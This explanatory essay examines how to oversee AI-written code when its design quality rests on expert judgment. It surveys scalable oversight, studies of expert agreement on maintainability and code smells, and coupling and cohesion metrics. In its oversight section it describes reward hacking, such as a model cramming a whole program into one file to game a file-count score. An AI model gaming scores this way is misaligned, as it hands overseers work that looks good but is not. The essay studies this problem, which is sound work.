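# Overseeing AI outputs whose quality rests on expert design judgment: the case of software

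## Correct code and well-designed code

Software design covers how programmers divide a program's code into files and smaller units, what each unit does, and how much each relies on the others. Two programs can behave identically and still have very different designs. The difference matters mostly to whoever has to change the code later. AI systems increasingly write that code. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Automated tests can check much of whether such code works, but teams usually rely on experienced developers to judge whether it is well designed. This makes software a useful case of the more general problem of supervising AI work whose quality rests on expert judgment.

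### One payment program, two designs

Suppose an online shop accepts cards and bank transfers. Its program handles payments in five files, which build the checkout page, calculate the fee, take the money, issue refunds and print receipts. A programmer could organise this code in two ways.

In the scattered version, each of the five files contains separate instructions for cards and transfers. For example, the fee file has a fee for each, and the refund file has a procedure for each. In the central version, a sixth file holds one entry per payment type, with its display name, fee, charging and refund procedures, and receipt text. The other five files look up what they need there and don't name any payment type.

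Both versions pass the same tests. Now the shop wants to accept gift cards. A programmer adds an entry to one file in the central version, but has to find and edit five files in the scattered version. Anyone who misses the refund file will release a program that accepts gift cards and then fails at the first refund.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, gives a fuller example of the same kind. The program took lines of text, rotated each line word by word, and printed all the rotations in alphabetical order. One design made each processing step a module, or separate unit of the program. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines. Parnas listed five decisions that a later programmer might well change. A new input format would require editing one module in either design. If the program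 no longer held every line in memory, the programmer would have to edit every module in the first design but only one in the second. Yet the two programs could be identical after assembly into machine code. Parnas explains that the computer needs only the runnable form of a program, while people use other forms to change, document and understand it.

### Terms

Correctness is whether a program does its job. The international standard for software product quality, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines functional correctness as the capability to provide accurate results to the intended users. Design quality is how well the code is organised for the people or AI agents who must understand and change it. The most studied part of design quality is maintainability, which is how easily someone can understand, correct and extend the code.

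The standard's definition of maintainability, reproduced on the software-quality reference site arc42, refers to modification "by the intended maintainers". In *Maintainability*, Kazman, Bianco and colleagues (2020) measure the property by how much work changes require, and add that this may depend on the skill and knowledge of whoever makes them. Whoever wrote the scattered payment program probably remembers all five places, but a newcomer does not. An AI agent that can search the whole program in seconds may be hindered less by the scattering than the newcomer, though someone would have to measure that.

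Coupling is how strongly one part of a program depends on other parts, and cohesion is how closely the contents of one part belong together. Constantine developed both ideas over nearly ten years, and Stevens, Myers and Constantine set them out in *Structured design* (1974). They were concerned about "ripple" effects, where a change in one part causes errors in another, and fixing those errors causes more elsewhere. The profession's current reference work, the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, keeps nearly the same definitions and reports that most design methods recommend weak coupling and high cohesion.

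The two words need to be applied to the payment program with care. The five files of the scattered version must all change together because they all depend on which payment types exist, but they need not refer to one another at all. In the central version, all five refer to the sixth file, so a tool that only counted references between files could rate the central version as more tightly coupled. Stevens and colleagues already thought a simple index of coupling would be difficult to establish, because coupling depends on how complicated a connection is, whether it reaches inside the other module, and what passes along it.

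Cohesion is even harder to judge. Stevens and colleagues ranked modules on a six-step scale, from those whose contents have no meaningful relationship to those whose contents all serve a single function. One module they placed near the bottom edits every kind of data record and begins with a four-way branch on the record type. The scattered refund file, with its branches for cards and transfers, looks rather like that module. But a developer could reply that everything in the file serves refunds, which would put it near the top.

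A code smell is a named pattern in code that developers take as a sign of poor design. *Code smells, explained* (Bergmann, 2026) recounts that Kent Beck coined the term and Martin Fowler's book *Refactoring* (1999) made it popular. A standard example is near-identical logic in several files, and the scattered version has such logic in five places. Real Python's *code smell* describes a smell as "a hint worth investigating rather than a defect to fix on sight". The repetition may do no harm if the shop never accepts a third payment method.

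### What a test suite can establish

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In the payment program, a test might pay 100 euros by card, check the fee, request a refund and check that 100 euros come back. SWEBOK's *Software Testing* stresses that any suite covers a finite set of cases from a usually infinite domain. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* also repeats Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that none remain. A pass therefore supports only the claim that the program behaved as expected on the cases tested. That claim also depends on what the guide calls an oracle, the person or mechanism that decides whether a result counts as correct.

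Even this limited claim can weaken when an AI system writes the code. Benchmarks for AI coding agents rely mainly on unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tests capture only a narrow notion of functional correctness. Developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, so the AI often generates the tests along with the code. Such tests are not independent evidence, because an agent that misunderstood the shop's refund rule could build the same misunderstanding into both.

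Better tests would fix that problem but wouldn't show whether the code is well designed. Tests check what the program does when it runs, and the scattered and central versions do the same thing for every payment type that exists today. A complete mathematical proof of correctness would have the same limitation, since it too would concern behaviour.

Tests do help when the code changes. In regression testing, programmers rerun old tests after an edit to check that it broke nothing. This would catch a gift-card edit that accidentally broke card payments, and it makes either version safer to change. It would not catch the missing gift-card refund unless someone had written a test for it. Test results also wouldn't show that a programmer spent an afternoon looking for the five files.

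### Scalable oversight and the chain behind it

An experienced developer could read both versions and notice the difference. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when people cannot do this kind of checking fully or efficiently themselves. Researchers have defined it in two ways, one based on the resources that checking requires and the other on people's ability to do it.

The definition based on the resources needed for evaluation comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper considers cases where the designer has some way to evaluate the true objective but lacks the resources to use it often. In its example of an office-cleaning robot, the true objective is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on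 quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Such a signal is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality one cares about. The paper suggests combining a few thorough evaluations with many quick ones, and having the system learn when the quick ones are valid.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, emphasize the ability of the systems. They describe the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills, using labels, reward signals or critiques that stay reliable as the systems improve. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both difficulties and gives generating complex code as an example of work that is hard to evaluate.

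For software, the amount of work oversight takes seems to be the more pressing problem at the moment. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before experts become unable to understand it. They also know of no documented case of a frontier lab using in production the kind of scalable oversight protocols that Bowman and colleagues had in mind.

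Under either definition, oversight relies on the same three steps. An AI system produces an output, such as a pull request (a proposed change to a software project). A measure or a judge then scores it. The measure might come from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. The judge might be a maintainer (a developer who decides which changes enter the project) or an AI judge (a language model that grades outputs). People then use the score to accept or reject the output, or as a training signal that makes the model more likely to produce whatever scored well.

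Errors in the score do more damage in training than in code review. If a maintainer relies on a mistaken score to accept the scattered payment program, the project gains one awkward piece of code. In training, the model adapts to the mistake and can learn to raise the score without improving the code, which is called reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a good metric tends to stop being one when people make it a target. For example, a robot rewarded for how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes along with cleaning, might pour bleach down the drain. Similarly, if code is scored by the number of files a programmer must edit to add a payment type, where fewer is better, a model could get a perfect score by putting the entire program in a single file.

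The chain also needs something to check the scores against. Bowman and colleagues propose experiments in which non-experts supervise a model with whatever methods they like, and experts take part only at the end, to grade the outcome. Bowman and colleagues treat the experts' evaluation as an upper bound on the quality of supervision, but in their own trial they replaced the experts with multiple-choice questions that had known answers. The payment program has no answer key, and if two senior developers disagree about which version is better, it is unclear what the upper bound would be.

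### Three ways for a design score to be wrong

Suppose an AI agent submits the scattered version and it gets a high score for design.

One possible explanation is that the judge lacked facts about the code. A reviewer who saw only the refund file would find short, readable instructions for cards and transfers and have no reason to suspect that four other files contain parallel lists. More reading time, a better tool, or an assistant that points out the other four files can correct this error. Methods such as critique and debate, in which AI systems raise or contest points for a human judge, are most obviously useful here.

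A judge who has read every line may still be wrong about which changes will come, because the code doesn't show that. The central version is better if the shop adds payment types. If the next change is a new rule for recording all refunds, the scattered version has little or no disadvantage, because it already keeps its refund procedures together. Similarly, one of the changes on Parnas's list, a new input format, required changing one module in both designs. Product plans and the history of past changes offer some evidence of what will come, and waiting offers more. This problem also partly affected Parnas's preferred design. In hindsight, one of its modules fixed the order of the rotated lines unnecessarily, which ruled out some later ways of building the program, and Parnas called this a design error.

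Experts can also agree about the code and the likely changes but weigh them differently. One developer prefers the central version because it is easy to extend, while another prefers the scattered version because a reader can follow a refund from start to finish in one file. Speed can also conflict with changeability. Parnas warned that the design with hidden decisions would run much less efficiently if programmers implemented it in the ordinary way, because control would pass between modules so often. More facts about the program would not resolve these disagreements. Someone has to decide how much weight each quality gets, and a score is right or wrong only relative to that decision. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists identifying a suitable target among the fundamental challenges for scalable oversight, alongside verifying that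 a method approximates the target.

Two reviewers might give different scores for any of these reasons, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. A project could find out by giving both reviewers the same information, then asking each to forecast the next year's changes. Any disagreement that remained after they shared facts and forecasts would mostly be about how they weight their priorities. This matters for oversight because a tool that supplies missing facts will look ineffective, perhaps unfairly, if the reviewers were actually disagreeing about priorities.

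### What the evidence has to answer

Parnas could count the modules that each change would touch to show that his preferred design was easier to change. He offered only "my subjective judgment" that it was also easier to understand. Much of the advice on software design also rests on subjective judgment, so whether anyone can supervise AI systems on design quality depends on three empirical questions.

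- Do experts agree about design when they judge the same code independently, by more than chance would produce?
- Do metrics such as coupling and cohesion track the experts' judgments?
- Does either the judgment or the metric predict how much later changes cost?

A favourable answer to one of these questions does not guarantee favourable answers to the others. Experts could agree because they learned the same conventions, and a metric could closely match their opinions even if neither was strongly related to later cost. An AI system trained on such a metric would learn the conventions. A metric could also predict cost fairly well while experts disagreed with it and with one another, in which case it might be a better guide than they are. Mo, Cai and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Decoupling Level* that, despite decades of research on metrics, nobody could reliably measure whether one design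 was more maintainable than another.

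## How far experts agree about software design

### Agreement beyond chance

Most code in a working program is unremarkable. Two reviewers who each object to only a few pieces will therefore agree about most of the code, even if they object to different pieces. Researchers who study inter-rater agreement (how often independent raters give the same item the same rating) usually correct for this with kappa, a statistic Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960.

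Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 classes, where a class is a unit of code that groups data with the operations on it. Each reviewer lists 10 classes as badly designed, and 4 classes are on both lists.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A passes | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The reviewers give the same verdict on 4 + 84 = 88 classes, so their raw agreement is 88%. If each had flagged 10 classes at random, the probability of both flagging a particular class would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability of both passing it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. They would have agreed on 82% of the classes without sharing any view of design. Kappa is the agreement they achieved above that level, as a fraction of the most they could have achieved above it:

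$$\kappa = \frac{0.88 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = \frac{0.06}{0.18} \approx 0.33$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A later version, Fleiss' kappa, handles three or more raters. Most of this literature uses Landis and Koch's scale, which labels values up to 0.20 as slight agreement, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate and up to 0.80 as substantial. These labels are only conventions, and "fair" seems generous here, because in 6 of every 10 classes that one reviewer flagged, the other flagged nothing.

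Kappa also depends on how common the problem is. If both reviewers had flagged half of the classes and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. It is therefore risky to compare kappas across studies whose code contained different proportions of bad design.

### Seventy professionals and 519 classes

For *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020), Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner collected 1,976 ratings of Java code from 70 quality analysts, researchers and developers, from companies including BMW, Facebook and Oracle. The code came from five open-source and four commercial projects totalling about 1.4 million lines. There were too many files to rate them all, roughly 15,000, so the researchers grouped them by their metrics and sampled more heavily from the small, unusual groups. The resulting dataset has 519 classes with at least three valid ratings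 each.

For each class, a rater responded to five statements: the code was easy to read, its meaning was clear, it was complex, it should be split up, and it was maintainable overall. The four-point scale ran from strong agreement to strong disagreement, with no neutral option.

Schnappinger and colleagues then compared all 2,872 pairs of ratings of the same class. In 73.4% of the pairs, the raters differed on at least one statement. In 17.2%, they differed by more than five points in total across the five statements, or more than one point per statement on average. In 1.2%, they differed by more than ten points in total. One expert rated a class 1, 1, 3, 4, 1, and another rated it 4, 3, 1, 1, 4. The class contained both simple and complex operations, and it had unhelpful variable names but good documentation, so there were grounds for both sets of ratings.

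The 73.4% figure sounds worse than it is, because raters had to match on all five questions to count as agreeing. If matches on the five questions were independent, two raters who matched 77% of the time on each would differ on at least one question in 73% of pairs. (Matches are probably somewhat correlated, in which case the rate for each question was lower than 77%.) The 17.2% figure is more informative, but the researchers report no kappa, so it is hard to tell how far the experts' agreement exceeded chance. Chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement. After the researchers combined the ratings, 78% of the classes were rated maintainable, and two raters who each called 78% of classes maintainable at random would agree on whether a class was maintainable about 66% of the time.

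When two experts in the study gave identical answers to the four specific questions, they also agreed on overall maintainability in 765 cases and differed in 24, an agreement rate of about 97%. This suggests that the experts disagreed mostly about how readable, clear, complex or oversized a class was, and less about how to weigh those qualities against each other. I expect the true picture to be less clear-cut.

 

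Experts may form an overall impression first and fit the specific answers to it, and many of the matching pairs probably concerned easy classes.

To keep the rating time manageable, Schnappinger and colleagues showed raters one class at a time, along with its location in the project. They acknowledge that this leaves out coupling and duplicated code between classes, which they regard as major aspects of quality. In the payment program, a rater would judge the refund file without seeing the other four. Their results therefore reflect the quality of individual classes and provide little evidence about how well the program as a whole was divided up.

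### Agreement about code smells

Raters might agree more about named code smells, since they at least have a definition to work from. Alkharabsheh, Alawadi and colleagues (2021) tested agreement on two of these smells in *Analysing Agreement Among Different Evaluators in God Class and Feature Envy Detection*. Developers call a class a God class when it has grown to control too much of the program. Feature envy is when a method (a named operation within a class) works more with another class's data than with its own, so this smell bears directly on coupling.

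The researchers got usable responses from 92 people in 20 countries, whom they recruited through a professional association, social networks, companies and emails to people who had published on smells. They reminded each respondent of the definitions of the two smells and provided links to five classes in Lucene, an open-source search library, where respondents could also look at the surrounding code. Respondents then marked each class as having one smell, the other, both or neither.

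The researchers could not distinguish the agreement from chance for either smell (p = 0.057 for God class and 0.44 for feature envy). When they dropped respondents with no experience of smells, kappa for God class was 0.019, which is statistically significant but negligible in practice. The highest kappa was 0.24, for God class among Europeans with some experience of smells. Alkharabsheh and colleagues suggest that this group contained many of the smell researchers they had emailed. They ran more than 100 tests, so a few of their weaker positive results probably arose by chance, though the European result had a p-value near zero.

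This is weaker evidence about experts than the number of respondents suggests. It covers only five classes, and an unlucky choice of borderline cases could push kappa towards zero. Only 13% of the respondents described themselves as experts, while 49% described themselves as beginners or as having no experience with smells.

Souza (2017), in *Histrategy*, had 75 developers judge code for 15 smells. For each smell, 12 developers read the same definition and judged whether each of the same 15 pieces of code had the smell. Agreement was highest for God class, feature envy, long method and data class (a class that holds data and does little else), with kappas between 0.24 and 0.32. For the other smells, kappa was below 0.15, and mostly below 0.10. Even for long method, all 12 developers agreed on only 2 of the 15 pieces of code, and no two developers gave the same answers on all 15.

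*Two Experiments on Subjective Evaluation of Code Evolvability* (Mäntylä, 2005) found high agreement, but only on some questions. In the study, 46 students spent five minutes on each of 10 methods. They rated how much each method suffered from being too long, having too many parameters (the inputs a method takes) and feature envy, and whether someone should refactor it, which means restructuring the code without changing its behaviour. Mäntylä measured agreement with Kendall's W, which compares how raters rank the items and runs from 0 to 1.

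| Question | Raters | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| Too many parameters | 46 | 0.82 |
| Method too long | 46 | 0.78 |
| Feature envy | 44 | 0.24 |
| Should be refactored | 45 | 0.35 |
| Should be refactored (second experiment) | 36 | 0.40 |

For comparison, Mäntylä calculated W for the five judges at a 2004 ski-jumping World Cup event and got 0.89 over 50 jumps. The students came fairly close to that on length and parameters, which anyone can count. They were far below it on whether to refactor, which is closer to what a maintainer decides in a review.

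### Why some studies find more agreement

Mäntylä's students showed high agreement about long methods, while Souza's developers showed only fair agreement. Part of the reason may be that the first result is a Kendall's W, which measures how similarly people rank items, and the second is a kappa, which measures how often their verdicts match beyond chance. Suppose two reviewers rank ten methods by length in the same order, but one thinks the longest two are too long and the other thinks the longest six are. Their W would be 1, but their yes-or-no verdicts would match on only six of the ten methods. That is 60% agreement, where 44% would be expected by chance, so their kappa would be 0.29, about what Souza found.

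So developers may agree about which code is worse and still disagree about what is bad enough to flag. If so, reviewers' answers should be more reproducible when they compare two designs than when they accept or reject a single one. Neither study tested this directly, and the two studies used different people and different code.

Experience explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. In Mäntylä's experiments, the students' backgrounds accounted for between 1% and 9% of the variation in their ratings, although students vary less in experience than professionals do. When Souza looked only at the developers in each group who reported above-average experience, kappa rose to 0.43 for long method but fell slightly for God class. Some of these subgroups had only four people. Alkharabsheh's respondents with more than five years' experience agreed on God classes slightly more than chance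 would predict, with a kappa of about 0.04 after people who knew nothing about smells were excluded.

Working at the same company seems to increase agreement in some cases. Schnappinger and colleagues found large differences in only 9.9% of rating pairs within one company, compared with 17.2% overall, but they found no similar drop in other groups. The company's employees may also have rated different code from the other participants, because access to the commercial projects was restricted. In Souza's study, industry developers reached moderate agreement on long methods, while academics reached only slight agreement. Souza suggests that company style rules may explain the difference. A rule about method length would give developers a shared threshold, even if the threshold was a poor one.

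Developers who know the same codebase can also disagree about it. In *Subjective evaluation of software evolvability using code smells*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2006) asked developers at a Finnish software company about code smells in the company's own product. The developers' perceptions conflicted, and their backgrounds partly explained the differences. According to Alkharabsheh and colleagues' summary, 12 developers took part. The lead developers reported more structural smells, while the others reported more duplicated and unused code. Perhaps each group noticed what caused it trouble in its own work.

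Results are inconsistent on whether seeing more of the surrounding code affects how well raters agree about feature envy. It ought to, since nobody can detect feature envy without knowing what the other classes do. Agreement was poor in Mäntylä's experiments and indistinguishable from chance in Alkharabsheh's, where respondents could open the rest of the project. In Souza's study, feature envy was among the four smells with the most agreement.

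Loose definitions probably account for much of the disagreement. Alkharabsheh and colleagues also ran five smell detectors on 12,587 classes from 24 projects. All five flagged the same 24 classes as God classes, while one detector flagged 856 that none of the others did. These differences must come from the rules and thresholds each tool's developers chose, since fatigue and loss of interest don't affect software. People seem to differ in a similar way. Junionello, de Mello and colleagues report in *Revealing Developers’ Arguments on Validating the Incidence of Code Smells* that developers tend to follow different but complementary strategies when they check a suspected smell.

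Some of the disagreement between people may come from each person rating inconsistently. These studies could not test this, because none of them had the same person rate the same code twice. Maintainers who re-review changes their projects had already merged do not accept all of them, which suggests that such inconsistency is a real possibility.

### Finding a consensus label

Anyone who uses expert ratings to evaluate a metric or train a model has to combine conflicting ratings into one. A majority vote would do this, but it treats every rater as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene popularised a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves. In their example, clinicians diagnose a patient and there is no independent way to establish the right diagnosis. Schnappinger and colleagues used an adapted version of this method to give each of their classes a single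 label.

The method goes back and forth between guessing the true labels and estimating how often each rater gets them wrong:

1. Start with a provisional label for each class, such as the majority rating.
2. Treat the provisional labels as correct. Work out how common each label is and, for each rater, how often they give each possible rating to classes with each label.
3. Recalculate the probability of every label for every class. To do this, multiply how common the label is by the probability that each rater would have given the rating they gave if that label were correct. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
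4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and continue until they stop changing.

Suppose the estimate from step 2 is that 20% of classes are badly designed. Reviewer A flags 90% of the bad classes and 5% of the good ones. Reviewers B and C each flag 50% of the bad classes and 30% of the good ones. Now A flags a class that B and C pass. The probability that a class is bad and gets these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.045. The probability that it is good and gets them is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.020. The class is therefore bad with probability 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.020), or about 70%, even though two of the three reviewers passed it.

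Schnappinger and colleagues started from weighted ratings instead of a majority vote, giving less weight to ratings that were suspiciously fast or self-contradictory. They did not use job titles or years of experience, partly because their industrial partners did not consider long experience a dependable sign of reliability.

Estimating a rater's error rates requires many ratings. On a four-point scale, a full description of one rater's errors has 12 independent numbers, and the 70 professionals supplied only about 28 ratings each. Only 40 of the 519 classes ended up with the worst label, so a typical rater would have seen about two of them. Two classes provide very little evidence of how well a rater recognises seriously bad code, which is what an overseer would most like to know.

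### How much extra raters help

Simple averaging also reduces noise, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. Suppose each rating is the sum of a component that all raters share and an error of the rater's own. The reliability of a rating, r, is the fraction of its variance that comes from the shared component. It is also the correlation one would expect between two raters' scores. If r is 0.4, then 40% of the variance is shared and 60% is individual error. Averaging three raters leaves the shared part alone but divides the error variance by three, from 60 to 20. The reliability of the average is then 40 / (40 + 20), or 0.67. For k raters, the formula is:

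$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With r = 0.4, it takes six raters to reach 0.80 and 14 to reach 0.90.

A correlation of 0.4 between raters seems a realistic starting value for broad design judgments. Converting Kendall's W into the average correlation between pairs of raters gives about 0.34 and 0.38 for Mäntylä's two results on refactoring. The figure for the number of parameters is about 0.81, so a second rater would add much less there.

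Reliability also depends on how much the items being rated differ. In *Three Empirical Studies on the agreement of reviewers*, Kitchenham, Sjøberg and colleagues (2012) had eight researchers judge four published papers about software experiments. For a single overall judgment, the reliability was 0.60 for one judge and 0.92 for the average of eight, in line with the formula. But one paper scored far below the other three, and they caution that high values may reflect differences between the papers more than good judging. Reviewers can easily agree that a terrible design is worse than a decent one, but several attempts by one AI model at the same task may be much more alike, in which case reviewers would need more ratings to tell them apart.

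### The limit on a metric's correlation

Noise in the ratings also limits how well any metric can appear to match them. Imagine a metric that measured the shared component perfectly. It still could not predict each rater's individual errors, so its correlation with the ratings would fall short of 1. The highest correlation to expect is the square root of the ratings' reliability. With a reliability of 0.4, that is 0.63 for a single rater. For an average of three raters, with a reliability of 0.67, it is 0.82. If the metric is noisy too, the limit is lower:

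$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{r_{\text{ratings}} \times r_{\text{metric}}}$$

A static analyser always gives the same result for the same code, so random error in the metric is usually not the problem. If such a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with one expert's ratings, its estimated correlation with the shared component is 0.5 / 0.63, or 0.79. A metric with a mediocre observed correlation may therefore be quite good, but an observed correlation of 0.2 would rise only to 0.32 after the same correction.

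The same limit applies to models that predict expert ratings from metrics, and to AI judges. The limit depends on the raters' errors being unrelated to the metric. If one expert personally dislikes long classes, a line count could correlate with that expert's ratings more closely than the limit allows, because it would predict the dislike as well as the quality. In small samples, a correlation can also exceed the limit by chance.

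### Whether reviewers should confer

A project could have its reviewers discuss the code and agree on a rating instead of adding more independent raters. The most relevant experiments, by Kitchenham and colleagues, concern research papers rather than code, and their results conflict with each other.

Eight researchers, including Kitchenham and Sjøberg, separately scored four papers on a nine-question checklist, in work first reported in *Can We Evaluate the Quality of Software Engineering Experiments?* (2010). They later reread the papers, revised their scores, wrote down their reasons and worked in pairs by email to produce joint scores. The average kappas before and after were as follows.

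| Paper | Between individuals | Between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.63 |

Across the four papers, mean kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.50, but this is little evidence that the discussion itself helped. A pair's joint score draws on two people, which alone should make it more reliable. If the pairs had only averaged their scores, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a rise from 0.31 to about 0.48, treating kappa as a rough measure of reliability. The researchers had also read each paper a second time with no time limit, which may also have raised agreement.

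For the 2012 report, Kitchenham and colleagues ran a more formal experiment with volunteers at a research meeting. They randomly assigned people to work alone, in pairs or in threes, and gave them an hour to score one of two papers from the same set. The experiment produced usable results from 48 people. Individuals' scores agreed with one another more closely than those of pairs or threes. This is surprising, because pooling two or three opinions should have improved agreement even if the discussion didn't help.

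Kitchenham and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The volunteers did not know the checklist, and half of the teams criticised it. Two of the three-person teams complained that they had too little time, and another dropped out. A senior or talkative member is also more likely to dominate a discussion held face to face than one held by email. Groups have less of an advantage over individuals when a question has no demonstrably correct answer. The experiment was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect, so it does not establish that discussion does harm.

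The results on time spent were clearer. An individual took about 35 minutes and a pair about 55, so a pair used about 110 minutes of people's time, while three people working separately would have used about 105. Kitchenham and colleagues recommend using three independent reviewers and taking the median of their scores, with discussion or a fourth reviewer only if the three strongly disagree.

It is unclear how far this carries over to software design. The checklist items were mostly about whether a paper described details such as its sample or method of analysis, and all the reviewers had the whole paper. In a code review, one reviewer may know something the others don't, such as what the other payment files contain, and sharing it changes what everyone is judging. Sharing such knowledge seems more promising than arguing about whether the code deserves a 2 or a 3. Recording each reviewer's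 rating before the discussion would help distinguish these two kinds of exchange, and it would preserve the independent ratings in case the discussion made them worse.

### Errors and priorities that averaging leaves in place

The Spearman–Brown formula treats everything that raters share as part of what they are trying to measure, including shared mistakes, which averaging does not remove. If every reviewer learned from the same books that long classes are bad, they will all mark down a long class that happens to be easy to change. Averaging the ratings of a hundred such reviewers would give a very consistent score that is still too low.

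Two of the smell detectors that Alkharabsheh and colleagues tested, inCode and inFusion, agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1. Both descend from a third tool, iPlasma, so their agreement provides little independent confirmation. AI judges that share a model or have similar training data could have the same problem.

Raters can also all be wrong because they are missing the same information, as experts would be if they saw only the refund file. More ratings of that file would only make the result look more certain. To find such errors, someone has to look beyond the ratings, for example by comparing experts' forecasts of maintenance effort with the effort that later changes took.

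The Dawid–Skene method can make a shared error worse. If four of five reviewers routinely overlook duplicated code and the fifth flags it, the method will probably count the fifth reviewer's flags as false alarms and give that person's ratings less weight. Its basic form assumes that raters make mistakes independently of one another, given the true label, but reviewers with the same training may tend to make the same mistakes.

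Developers can also disagree because their priorities differ, without any of them being mistaken. Suppose half the developers prefer the central version of the payment program and, on a four-point scale, give it a 4 and the scattered version a 1. The other half have different priorities and give the opposite scores. Both versions average 2.5. Adding more developers from each half makes that average more precise, but none of them thinks the two designs are equally good.

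Schnappinger and colleagues found a class on which four raters split into two pairs with opposing views. They don't explain the split, so it may have come from different priorities or different readings of the code. Any method that produces a single label has to treat at least some of those raters as wrong. If the split reflected different priorities, it would be more useful to keep both sets of ratings, or to have the project decide which kinds of change matter most and ask everyone to rate the code for those.

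## How coupling and cohesion are measured

Stevens and colleagues judged coupling and cohesion by reading the code, but a static analyser needs a rule for counting. Most of these rules apply to classes, whose methods work on fields (the data that a class stores). *A Unified Framework For Cohesion Measurement In Object-Oriented Systems* (Briand, Daly and Wüst) applies the older definition of cohesion to a class's methods and fields.

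*A metrics suite for object oriented design* (Chidamber and Kemerer, 1992) defined two of the best-known metrics, coupling between objects (CBO) and lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM). In a survey of 78 developers reported in *Do We Need Improved Code Quality Metrics?* (Sharma and Spinellis, 2020), 26% said they monitored CBO and 19% monitored LCOM. More than half counted lines of code, and 26% used no metrics.

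### Four formulas

CBO is the number of other classes that a class uses or that use it, where using a class means using its methods or fields:

$$\text{CBO}(c) = \text{number of classes } d \neq c \text{ such that } c \text{ uses } d \text{ or } d \text{ uses } c$$

A lower CBO (coupling between objects) is better. A class that calls another a hundred times gets the same CBO as one that calls it once, so the metric doesn't measure most of what Stevens and colleagues thought mattered about a connection, such as how complicated it is.

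Sharma and Spinellis point out that the original definition of CBO is unclear about whether to count incoming links as well as outgoing ones. Suppose each file of the payment program holds one class, and the only links between them concern payment types. In the central version, the sixth class has a CBO of 5 if a tool counts both directions and 0 if it counts only outgoing links. The other five classes have a CBO of 1 either way. In the scattered version, every class has a CBO of 0. The scattered version therefore gets the better score under both readings, even though it is harder to extend.

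The three cohesion metrics below all start from which methods use which fields. For LCOM, take every pair of methods in the class. Let P be the number of pairs that have no field in common, and Q the number that share at least one:

$$\text{LCOM} = \max(P - Q,\ 0)$$

Lower scores are better, and 0 is the best possible. The name is confusing because researchers have since proposed several other formulas under it. Briand and Wüst's *Investigating Quality Factors in Object-Oriented Designs* lists five, including one that is simply P.

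LCOM5, the Henderson-Sellers version, is based on fields instead of pairs of methods. If the class has m methods, and each field is used by $\bar{\mu}$ of them on average, then:

$$\text{LCOM5} = \frac{m - \bar{\mu}}{m - 1}$$

Lower is better here too. The result is 0 if every method uses every field, and 1 if each field has only one method that uses it. It can exceed 1 if the class contains fields that no method uses.

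Tight class cohesion (TCC) is the fraction of method pairs that share a field:

$$\text{TCC} = \frac{Q}{m(m-1)/2}$$

TCC runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The full definition covers only public methods, which other classes may call. It also counts a method as using a field if that method calls another one that uses the field. Bieman and Kang introduced TCC in *Cohesion and reuse in an object-oriented system*. They found that most classes in a C++ system were quite cohesive, but that the classes developers reused most through inheritance were clearly less so. Inheritance lets one class take over the methods and fields of another, its superclass. Low cohesion had evidently not stopped developers from building on those classes.

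### One change that the metrics score differently

A class has four public methods, none of which calls another. Methods 1, 2 and 3 use field a, and only method 4 uses fields b and c. A programmer then rewrites method 3 so that it uses b and c instead of a.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users of field a | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | |
| Users of fields b and c | 4 | 3, 4 | |
| LCOM | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 2 = 2 | worse |
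| LCOM5 | (4 − 5/3) / 3 = 0.78 | (4 − 2) / 3 = 0.67 | better |
| TCC | 3/6 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 | worse |

The rewrite breaks two links between methods (1 with 3, and 2 with 3) and creates only one (3 with 4). LCOM and TCC get worse because they depend on the number of linked pairs. LCOM5 improves because it depends on the average number of methods that use each field. Field a loses one user while b and c gain one each, so the average rises from 5/3 to 2. LCOM5 counts both gains even though b and c now link the same two methods.

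It is hard to say which metric is right. Before and after the change, the class consists of two groups of methods that share no fields with each other, and a developer might want to split it in either case. LCOM3, one of the variants that Briand and Wüst list, counts such groups and gives 2 both times. Whether method 3 belongs with methods 1 and 2 or with method 4 depends on what method 3 is for, which none of the formulas measures.

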